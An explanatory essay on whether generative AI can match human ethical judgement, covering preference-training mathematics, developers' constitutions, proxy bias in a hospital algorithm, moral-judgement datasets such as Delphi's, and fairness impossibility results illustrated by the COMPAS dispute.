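# Can generative AI match human ethical judgement in war, medicine, lending and criminal justice?

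## What it means for a model to share human ethical judgement

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in answer to a request. Its most widely used form is the large language model ("model" for short). Developers train a model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer requests. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A model will accept almost any document and answer almost any question about it. People in armed forces, hospitals, banks and courts have begun to use models in work that leads to high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions that can take away a person's life, health, liberty or livelihood.

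Decisions in war, medicine, lending and criminal justice call for ethical judgement, which means deciding what one ought to do when several moral considerations bear on a case. A doctor with one free bed weighs urgency against the chance that treatment will help. A judge weighs the harm someone did against what a long sentence will do to that person. Whether a model can match people at this depends partly on how developers build it and partly on what counts as a match.

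### How developers make a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text. This formula gives the same weight to a correct guess at the next word whether the text is a racist pamphlet or a hospital's ethics code.

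*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model at this stage of training completes text and does not follow instructions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any later training, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped. Part of that change comes from repeating the prediction training on sample requests paired with good answers.

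Preference training follows. Human raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one. Ratings are expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. In the usual version the reward model gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y), and the scores fix the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

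P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The software also limits how much the main model changes, so that it doesn't lose its command of language.

Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the question of whether a doctor may override a frightened patient's refusal, and seven prefer the first. The reward scores that best fit this split differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. That difference reflects the size of the majority, but not what worried the other three or whether the seven liked the argument or just the tone. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a high reward means that most people think the response is good. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026),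 describes fitting such scores as inferring a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters.

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace human raters with an automatic check of the answer. Most ethical questions have no such check, which is one reason companies have added training on written principles. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. As Lambert describes it, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle from a list (for example, that it should not encourage violence), and rewrites it. The model is then trained on the rewrite. Next, a model uses the principles to pick the better answer from each pair, and its choices replace human ratings in preference training. Lambert's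 rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but biased, so a bias in the judging model affects the whole dataset.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long document that gives reasons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the document to write training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice between rules and judgement. Clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they can fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Judgement adapts to those cases but is harder to predict or check. Anthropic mostly favours judgement and keeps a few fixed prohibitions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one training set made using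 the constitution. A user brings a hard ethical problem, and Claude drafts advice, then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is more reserved about letting a model judge for itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a chain of command in which instructions from the company, developers and users carry different levels of authority, and the instruction with higher authority prevails in a conflict. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, therefore disagree about how much ethical judgement a model should exercise. Both accept that a model's behaviour can depart from the document its developer publishes. Anthropic adds that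 some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution, so a hospital or ministry that buys a purpose-built product cannot assume that the constitution describes it.

### Where a model enters a decision

A model can influence a decision or make it outright, as four invented cases show. In targeting, an intelligence officer has a model summarise three weeks of intercepted messages about a house. If the summary omits a line about children sleeping there, the commander who approves the strike never considers it. In triage, an emergency department has a model rank forty waiting patients from the nurses' notes, and the doctor sees them in that order. In sentencing, a judge asks a model to recommend a prison term and draft the reasons, and may change either. In lending, an online lender lets a model decide from the application and bank statements, and a refusal goes out without anyone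 at the company looking at it.

The officer, the doctor and the judge are using decision support, in which a model provides information, ranks options or drafts a decision, but a person formally makes it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, distinguishes AI that gathers and processes information, which should be neutral, from AI that suggests or carries out decisions, which cannot be. This distinction is useful, but the example of the house with the children shows that it is hard to maintain when the information is a summary, because choosing what to leave out is a judgement about what matters.

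Recommendations reflect values more obviously. In one of Paté-Cornell's examples, a patient's scan and needle biopsy were essentially negative, though the image was still slightly fuzzy. An AI system with a cautious setting, apparently based on risks to the general population, recommended a surgical test. The patient, who knew her family history and was concerned about the dangers of surgery, declined. Paté-Cornell argues that no single attitude to risk is correct, so advice can be factually accurate and still be wrong for the person who receives it.

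### Generative models and older scoring tools

Public discussion often fails to distinguish generative models from the statistical scoring systems that banks and courts used well before chatbots existed. An essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes tools that use patterns in past records to predict whether someone will default on a mortgage or commit a crime. Each tool takes a fixed set of fields, such as age, income or number of arrests, and returns a numerical score. Its developers fit it to recorded outcomes, so anyone who holds the records can later check whether about 30 per cent of people with a score of 30 per cent defaulted.

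A risk-scoring tool uses fixed fields to predict a single outcome, whereas a generative model takes in whatever text the user supplies, including a name, a neighbourhood or a turn of phrase that hints at someone's background. Its answer can change with the wording of the request, and often changes between two runs of the same request. It also gives reasons, which a scoring tool does not, but those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. Because of these differences, proof that an older risk score was biased, or a record of it performing well, is not direct evidence about a generative model. The two can still be used together, for example when a model drafts a court report that includes a risk score.

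Scoring tools and generative models can both inherit old injustices. A scoring tool learns from past decisions and their results, as the Chatham House essay stresses, and a generative model learns from what people wrote about them.

### Three standards for a good answer

People who say that a model "agrees with human values" may mean any of three things. The first is that the model picks what most people would pick. The second is that it follows professional and legal norms, such as the law of armed conflict, a hospital's triage protocol or the rules on fair lending. The third and most demanding is that it chooses for the right reasons, so that the considerations that make an answer appropriate are also the ones that lead the model to give it. Some researchers call this moral competence, as opposed to mere moral performance.

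The standards often coincide, which is why people confuse them. They differed in the case of Weldon Angelos, a 25-year-old record producer in Utah and a first offender, who carried a concealed gun while selling marijuana to an informant. A federal statute required five years in prison for the first gun count and 25 for each later one, so his three counts required 55 years. In November 2004 Judge Paul Cassell sentenced him to 55 years and one day without parole, according to *Unjust Mandatory Minimums Strike Again* (2004), a press release from the campaign group Families Against Mandatory Minimums. In his opinion in *United States v. Angelos*, Cassell called the result "unjust, cruel, and even irrational".

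A model in Cassell's place that agreed with ordinary people would have proposed much less than 55 years. The closest thing to a public verdict is the jury's recommendation, and Cassell wrote that 55 years substantially exceeded it. A model that followed the law would have answered 55 years. Professional opinion differed from the law, since the United States Sentencing Commission, an expert body that Congress created, thought roughly two years appropriate for the gun possession. According to the headnote in the law reporter's copy of *U.S. v. Angelos* (2004), the statute still survived an equal-protection challenge because Congress could plausibly have meant it as a deterrent.

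Choosing for the right reasons is harder to measure with a number. Cassell imposed the 55 years, saying that Congress had tied his hands, but urged the president to cut the term to no more than 18 years, the Sun Journal reported. Someone who believes that a judge must never take part in an injustice will think he got it wrong, while someone who fears what follows when judges set statutes aside will think he got it right. They disagree about how much weight a judge's office should have, but both are weighing relevant considerations: how serious the crime was, what worse offenders receive, and who has the authority to set punishments.

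Two models could both answer "55 years", one because texts about this statute tend to end with that figure and the other because the statute binds the court. Nobody could tell the models apart from that answer alone. But if the case file said that Congress had repealed the statute, the second model should give a much shorter sentence, while the first might still answer "55 years".

A model's reasons for its judgements matter because the next case will differ in some way from anything in training, though a patient who gets the right treatment seems to have no cause to care why the model ranked her first. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs during training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. *Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) gives an example of how much the right judgement can depend on context. Most people approve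 of correcting a group's past exclusion from a society's institutions, but almost everyone thinks it wrong to hand out medical supplies after a natural disaster by group membership alone. A model that had learned only to favour the disadvantaged group would hand out the supplies wrongly.

Rathje argued that developers trained models on culture and social approval but left out the part of human upbringing where someone explains why an act is wrong. Anthropic is trying to supply some of that with its newer training on explained reasons. This may work, or it may produce models that explain the reasons fluently but act on something else.

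### Two kinds of discrimination

Professional and legal norms include rules against discrimination, and lawyers distinguish two forms of it. Disparate treatment means treating otherwise identical people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. If a model approves a loan for Emily and refuses Lakisha the same loan on the same figures, that is disparate treatment, even if nobody told the model either applicant's race. Disparate impact means that a rule applied equally to everyone burdens one group more than another. Suppose a lender requires five unbroken years of employment, and 80 per cent of male applicants but only 60 per cent of female applicants meet the requirement, because more women have taken time out to raise children. The rule has a disparate impact on women even though it never mentions sex. Whether the law forbids it depends on the country, the field and how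 good the lender's reason is.

The test needed to find the problem depends on this distinction. A counterfactual audit submits the same case twice, changing only the person's identity, and compares the decisions. It can expose the unequal handling of Emily and Lakisha. It will not detect the harm caused by the employment rule, because a man and a woman with identical work histories get identical answers. Finding that harm requires comparing results across whole groups of applicants, and even then, several reasonable measures of group fairness can conflict.

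### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can show that a training method leaves something out, or that no system could meet two demands at once, but it can't show how often a particular model goes wrong. Experiments that put the same dilemmas to models and to members of the public measure agreement with majority opinion. Experiments that give models and judges the same case file come closer to measuring agreement with professional norms, provided that the judges agree among themselves. Simulated wars and nuclear crises show what models do in situations that nobody could stage for real, but nothing is at stake, and a model may respond to signs of that. Audits are good at catching disparate treatment in the cases the auditors thought to write. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so each result describes a named model at a particular date.

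Research on the inner workings of models, which traces or alters the computation behind an answer, comes closest to showing the reasons for that answer. Field trials measure what a professional and a model do together, and patients and defendants mostly encounter that combination rather than a model alone. Court filings, official investigations and other records of real use can prove that something happened to actual people, but they rarely show how often it happens, because the organisations that use the models hold most of the data.

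## Theory: how training on human data can miss ethical judgement

Developers have no agreed set of correct ethical answers, so they train models on what people have written, decided and preferred. Researchers have described six main ways this material can lead a model away from sound judgement. Several of the best-documented cases involve scoring tools or small classifiers, which are easier to analyse than a large language model.

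### Records of past discrimination

Suppose a bank's officers refused 30 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants with the same finances. A developer trains software on the bank's records to predict the officers' decisions, using the same −log p penalty that developers use for language models. If the two groups are equal in size, software that gives everyone a 37.5 per cent chance of refusal has an average penalty of about 0.662. Software that reproduces the gap has a lower penalty, about 0.650, so training favours the discriminatory version. Deleting the race column helps only if nothing else reveals race, and names and addresses often do.

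Crime records are also limited to what the police noticed. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Other researchers they cite used mobile phone movements to measure actual speeding, and still found differences in ticketing between neighbourhoods. A language model trained on arrest reports, court files and news stories about them therefore learns about the people the police chose to watch.

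Human officials learned from the same history, and nobody can retrain them from scratch. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) treats biased data as a problem for regulation. It models a policymaker with a view of social welfare, a designer with private aims, and what each knows. On an approach like this, biased data can still be useful to someone who knows the direction of the bias. A lender that knows its officers turned away too many creditworthy Black applicants can allow for that when it sets its approval threshold. But it is hard to know how much to adjust, because the lender never found out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

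Generative models also learn from text outside the bank's files, including court rulings against discriminatory lenders and histories of segregation. Developers can use preference training to push a model towards the lesson of those texts, that such discrimination is wrong.

### Proxies that stand in for the real goal

Accurate records can mislead too, if they measure the wrong thing. Hospitals in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and use commercial software to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using its inputs, its predictions and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would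 cost the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme.

Black and white patients with the same score from the tool went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and bias in dealings with doctors. Because of this gap in spending, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

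They then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next two to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could correct the tool's selections, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

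Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe this kind of bias as harder to detect than others. The hospital tool's bias was hard to detect because anyone who checked its predictions against later costs would have found them accurate for both races. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

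Still, the fault was largely repairable. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, 48,772 more by one measure. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only what the software predicted, from cost alone to a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

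The reward in preference training is also a proxy, but developers of language models cannot simply copy the repair. The hospital could count chronic conditions, which was a better measure than cost, but nobody has an equivalent count for good moral advice.

### Labels for facts and labels for verdicts

A developer who worries about copying biased verdicts might ask people only for facts and then apply a rule to them. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people who had not seen the code said which features each item had, and the researchers counted a violation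 if a person ticked any prohibited feature. Another twenty read the code and said whether each item broke it.

More items counted as violations under the factual method in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups of labellers differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the fact-based labels disagreed, the figure was 63 per cent. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were also harsher, wrongly flagging more items than classifiers trained on direct verdicts.

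Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge. People may want to be surer before they condemn because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a factual error misdescribes a picture. The researchers also tested other explanations. The gap remained when they told the factual group what setting the images came from. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did the order in which they asked for the verdict and the facts.

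One could object that the lenient group made the mistake. If the code prohibits showing a lot of skin, an outfit that does so breaks the code, even if the person judging it is sympathetic. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which method is correct, but they point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. They also cite an experiment by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime. Developers therefore can't assume that asking about facts separately is neutral, because it can make people either harsher or more lenient.

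The experiment used everyday rules and paid online workers as labellers. Its classifiers were also far smaller than current language models, whose training text is full of verdicts with reasons attached. But an organisation can recreate the problem by the way it uses a model. If an army has a model tag video for "adult male", "carrying long object" and "near checkpoint", and treats the combination as hostile, it has separated the facts from the verdict as the experiment did, and nobody in the process has a reason to hesitate over a borderline case.

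### How preference training exaggerates a majority

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. In one comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve people chose A and eight chose B. One person chose A thinking of a child who might keep a parent for ten years, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

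Suppose these twenty people were the raters in preference training. The reward model has to give A and B scores that predict a 60 per cent preference for A, so

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405

The developer then trains the main model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. Let p be the probability that the trained model picks A, and suppose that the starting model picked each patient half the time. Training looks for the p that maximises

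p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B) − β[p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)]

The expression in square brackets measures the distance from the even start, and β is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (r(A) − r(B))/β

If β is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.05 and p is about 0.98, so the trained model picks A about 98 times in 100 although the raters split 12 to 8. Dividing by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the odds to the tenth power, which turns 3 to 2 into about 58 to 1. A starting model that picked B nine times in ten would still pick A more than 86 per cent of the time after training.

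The same formula gives the following results for other majorities and other penalty weights, again from an even start:

| Raters who prefer A | Model picks A, β = 1 | Model picks A, β = 0.5 | Model picks A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the model reproduces the split exactly, so the exaggeration comes from a setting that developers control. Developers tend to prefer a lighter penalty because a heavy one also limits the improvements they want. They could instead offer raters a third answer that explains the disagreement or proposes a lottery, and reward the model for giving it if raters like it.

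A firm answer can also be defended in a single case. A kidney cannot be divided between two patients, so a hospital committee that voted 12 to 8 for patient A would give A the whole organ, and few people would call that a failure of ethics. But the committee knows that the vote was close, and next year's members may vote the other way. If a thousand hospitals used the same model, it would apply the narrow majority's view almost everywhere, with no sign that two-fifths of people disagreed.

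The formula gives 98 per cent when training reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, and a real reward model learns from many kinds of request at once, so models may be less firm, or firm in different cases. Experiments that present kidney cases to models test this directly.

### Judgements that change, and reasons that choices leave out

Relying on a single survey of preferences means assuming that people would give the same answers next week. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two hypothetical kidney patients at a time, in up to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. The descriptions covered eight features, including dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had sixty comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not remember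 them.

The researchers analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed more often when several features conflicted. People who weighed more features were less consistent, and people who took longer to decide were modestly less consistent.

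People whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people whose answers and priorities both stayed steady. For three of the four sessions used for training, the errors for the shifting group also grew with time since training. When GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was trained on everyone's pooled answers, it predicted individuals less well than the personal networks did in every group.

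Some of this inconsistency is surely noise, which a developer can average away by collecting enough answers. But noise is hard to distinguish from a change of mind. Even the most consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which may have been because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the recorded choices look the same. The participants were also laypeople who weren't deciding for real patients, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

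The earlier interviews suggest what recorded choices leave out. One participant considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, which they had heard was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two people cared about dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. In all, ten of the twenty participants used a threshold or a similar adjustment.

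Many earlier attempts to model moral choices gave every feature a fixed weight and added up the results. In such a model, a patient's second child must add as much to the score as the first, so the model cannot represent a person who thinks that the first child matters a great deal and the second makes no difference. Neural networks, including large language models, can represent such thresholds and exceptions, so this objection applies mainly to simple formulas. Keswani and colleagues reply that neural networks process information differently from people, and that explanations produced afterwards may not show any match between the two.

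Four of the twenty people interviewed also changed their view of which features mattered as they talked. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. A preference dataset would include this person's final choice but not the fact that they had reconsidered.

### Imitation and reasoning: the Delphi dispute

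In 2021 a team led by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Delphi, a system that gives short moral verdicts on everyday situations. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated, white American crowdworkers. Delphi's verdict on "killing a bear" was that it's wrong. The verdict changed to "it's okay" if the purpose was to save a child, but was "it's wrong" if the purpose was to please a child.

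In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that a generated judgement counted as correct if just two of three crowdworkers found it plausible. Some of the judgements were not moral ones, such as the verdict that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy. In the published version of the critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they called any such system "unsafe at any accuracy".

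Talat and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained Delphi would give the answers that its crowdworkers would have given in a poll at the time. Those answers might be useful for describing a population's opinions, including where they conflict, but a system that tells a user something is wrong is giving guidance, and conflicting opinions make that guidance contradictory. They add that moral views develop through debate and dissent, which an average of existing views cannot replace, and that nobody can hold a system like Delphi responsible for its verdicts. A Delphi trained on opinion in a slaveholding town in 1830 would have approved of slavery, and making it match that opinion more accurately would have made it approve more reliably.

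Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who created Delphi, answered much of this in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying people's judgements of many cases could reveal the patterns in their moral sense. They argue that learning from a large number of people leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles the researchers chose. They concede that crowds share prejudices and that Delphi has absorbed some of them. Rawls came to think that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles and judgements correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the end that starts from judgements, and they test two ways of adding principles.

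Principles could override the slaveholding town's views, so they answer the objection to averaging, at least in outline. But someone has to choose the principles and decide when they take priority, which brings back the discretion that Delphi was supposed to reduce. Anthropic's constitution for Claude raises the same issue on a larger scale.

The reply is weaker evidence that Delphi reasons. Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples, which measures moral performance. Its sensitivity to the child and the bear suggests that it does more than look up stored phrases, but a system could become that sensitive by learning which words tend to excuse an act. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgements. Such tests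 cannot separate moral competence from a good imitation of it, a difficulty sometimes called the facsimile problem.

### What more data or a stronger model would change

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error. If raters sometimes press the wrong button, or answer carelessly late in a session, a larger sample brings the average closer to what they think. Similarly, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when a proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, giving a predictor more information generally improves its predictions of that outcome.

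When a proxy is wrong in a consistent direction, adding information can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there. Adding the neighbourhood to the data correctly raises the predicted chance that this person will be arrested again, but wrongly suggests that they are more likely to offend. In general, let X be the basic information and Z an extra item. If Z tends to rise with the proxy and fall with the true outcome among people with the same X, then including Z makes the best predictor of the proxy worse at predicting the true outcome, provided that the predictor is linear in Z.

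Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 items, including past spending and demographic details, and another to predict it from only the 128 items about current health. The second model identified more patients with high medical needs at every programme size, and also more Black patients.

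The type of label can also matter more than the number of labels. In the study of invented codes, using factual labels instead of verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as deleting 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For online comments, a larger text classifier was 2.12 per cent more accurate than a smaller one when both were trained on factual labels. Training the smaller classifier on direct verdicts instead improved its accuracy by 5.54 per cent, although this result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

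Delphi improved steadily with more data, and a larger underlying model helped. But Jiang and colleagues reached 86.9 per cent agreement with 0.1 per cent of the training examples, and adding the remaining 99.9 per cent raised it to about 93 per cent. The gain was a closer match to the same crowdworkers. The kind of example mattered too, since a set that mixed bare actions with actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") did better than a set of bare actions seven times its size.

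More raters would not make the model's answer about the kidney less firm either. A million raters would establish that the split is 60 to 40, and more thorough training would bring the model closer to 98 per cent. Likewise, more files from the discriminatory bank would give a more precise estimate of the 45 per cent refusal rate. A longer record of kidney choices would show that people change their answers, but not why, unless researchers also asked for their reasons.

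A stronger model can represent a threshold or an exception that a simple formula misses, which more data alone cannot fix. Given an explicit principle, it may also detect that a set of loan files reflects discrimination and give those files less weight, which no predictor of past decisions would do unprompted. Someone still has to specify what the corrected decisions should look like, such as whether the lender should approve equal shares of Black and white applicants or make mistakes about each group at the same low rate.

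## Theory: why no decision rule can satisfy every measure of fairness

A lender could reasonably aim for equal approval rates, equal error rates, or risk estimates that are equally reliable for Black and white applicants. When one group defaults more often than the other, the lender generally cannot achieve all three. Researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). Interest revived in 2016, after a dispute over a risk score used in American courts.

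### Four measures

Suppose a court has a tool that marks each defendant as high-risk or low-risk, where high-risk means likely to commit another crime within two years. The share of a group who reoffend in that time is the group's base rate, p. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders marked high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders marked low-risk.

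Calibration applies to tools that give a probability. A tool is calibrated within a group if about 30 per cent of the members given a 30 per cent risk of reoffending do reoffend, and the same holds at every other score.

Each person the tool wrongly marks high-risk lowers the PPV and raises the false positive rate. The PPV is the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend, while the false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but are marked high-risk. A judge does not know whether a defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs the PPV to know how often a high-risk label is right. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the tool will mark such a person high-risk.

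### What happens when base rates differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links these quantities. Take a group of N defendants. Np of them reoffend, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of those, which makes Np(1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so the number of false positives is

FP = Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

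Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never wrongly marks anyone as high-risk.

Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 defendants with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3:

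| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, marked high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| Reoffend, marked low-risk | 150 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend, marked high-risk | 150 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend, marked low-risk | 350 | 740 |
| PPV | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False negative rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

If the court detains everyone marked high-risk, a defendant in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be detained as one in group B. This happens even though the court treats every label alike and the high-risk label is right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova also worked out the effect on sentences. If a high-risk label adds twelve months, people in group A who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.7 months more than those in group B (12 × 0.225).

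The court could require a false positive rate of 7.5 per cent for group A too. If it also kept the PPV at 70 per cent, the equation gives a false negative rate of 82.5 per cent for group A, so the tool would miss more than 400 of the 500 people who reoffend. Alternatively, the court could set a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Separate cut-offs equalised the error rates, but the PPV for the group with the lower base rate fell from 68.5 to 53.9 per cent, and overall accuracy from 75.1 to 72.9 per cent.

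Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores. They required that the score be calibrated within each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

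The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

For a base rate of 50 per cent this simplifies to x + y = 1, and for 20 per cent to 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool gives everyone the correct answer with certainty. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions.

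The proof applies to risk scores from any source, so a panel of judges estimating risk by instinct would face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness criteria is enough to show that a tool is fair, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares one average between the two groups, and groups that match on every listed average can still differ on an unlisted one.

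### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that its predictions were correct for 59 per cent of white defendants and 63 per cent of Black defendants, but that it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants. Among people with no new arrest in two years, Black defendants were about 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk.

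Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that the high-risk label had a similar PPV for both races. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended the tool and found it well calibrated.

Both sides had their figures broadly right. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of the 3,696 Black defendants and 39 per cent of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. Matching the false positive rates while holding the PPV at the white defendants' level would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated ProPublica's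 overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

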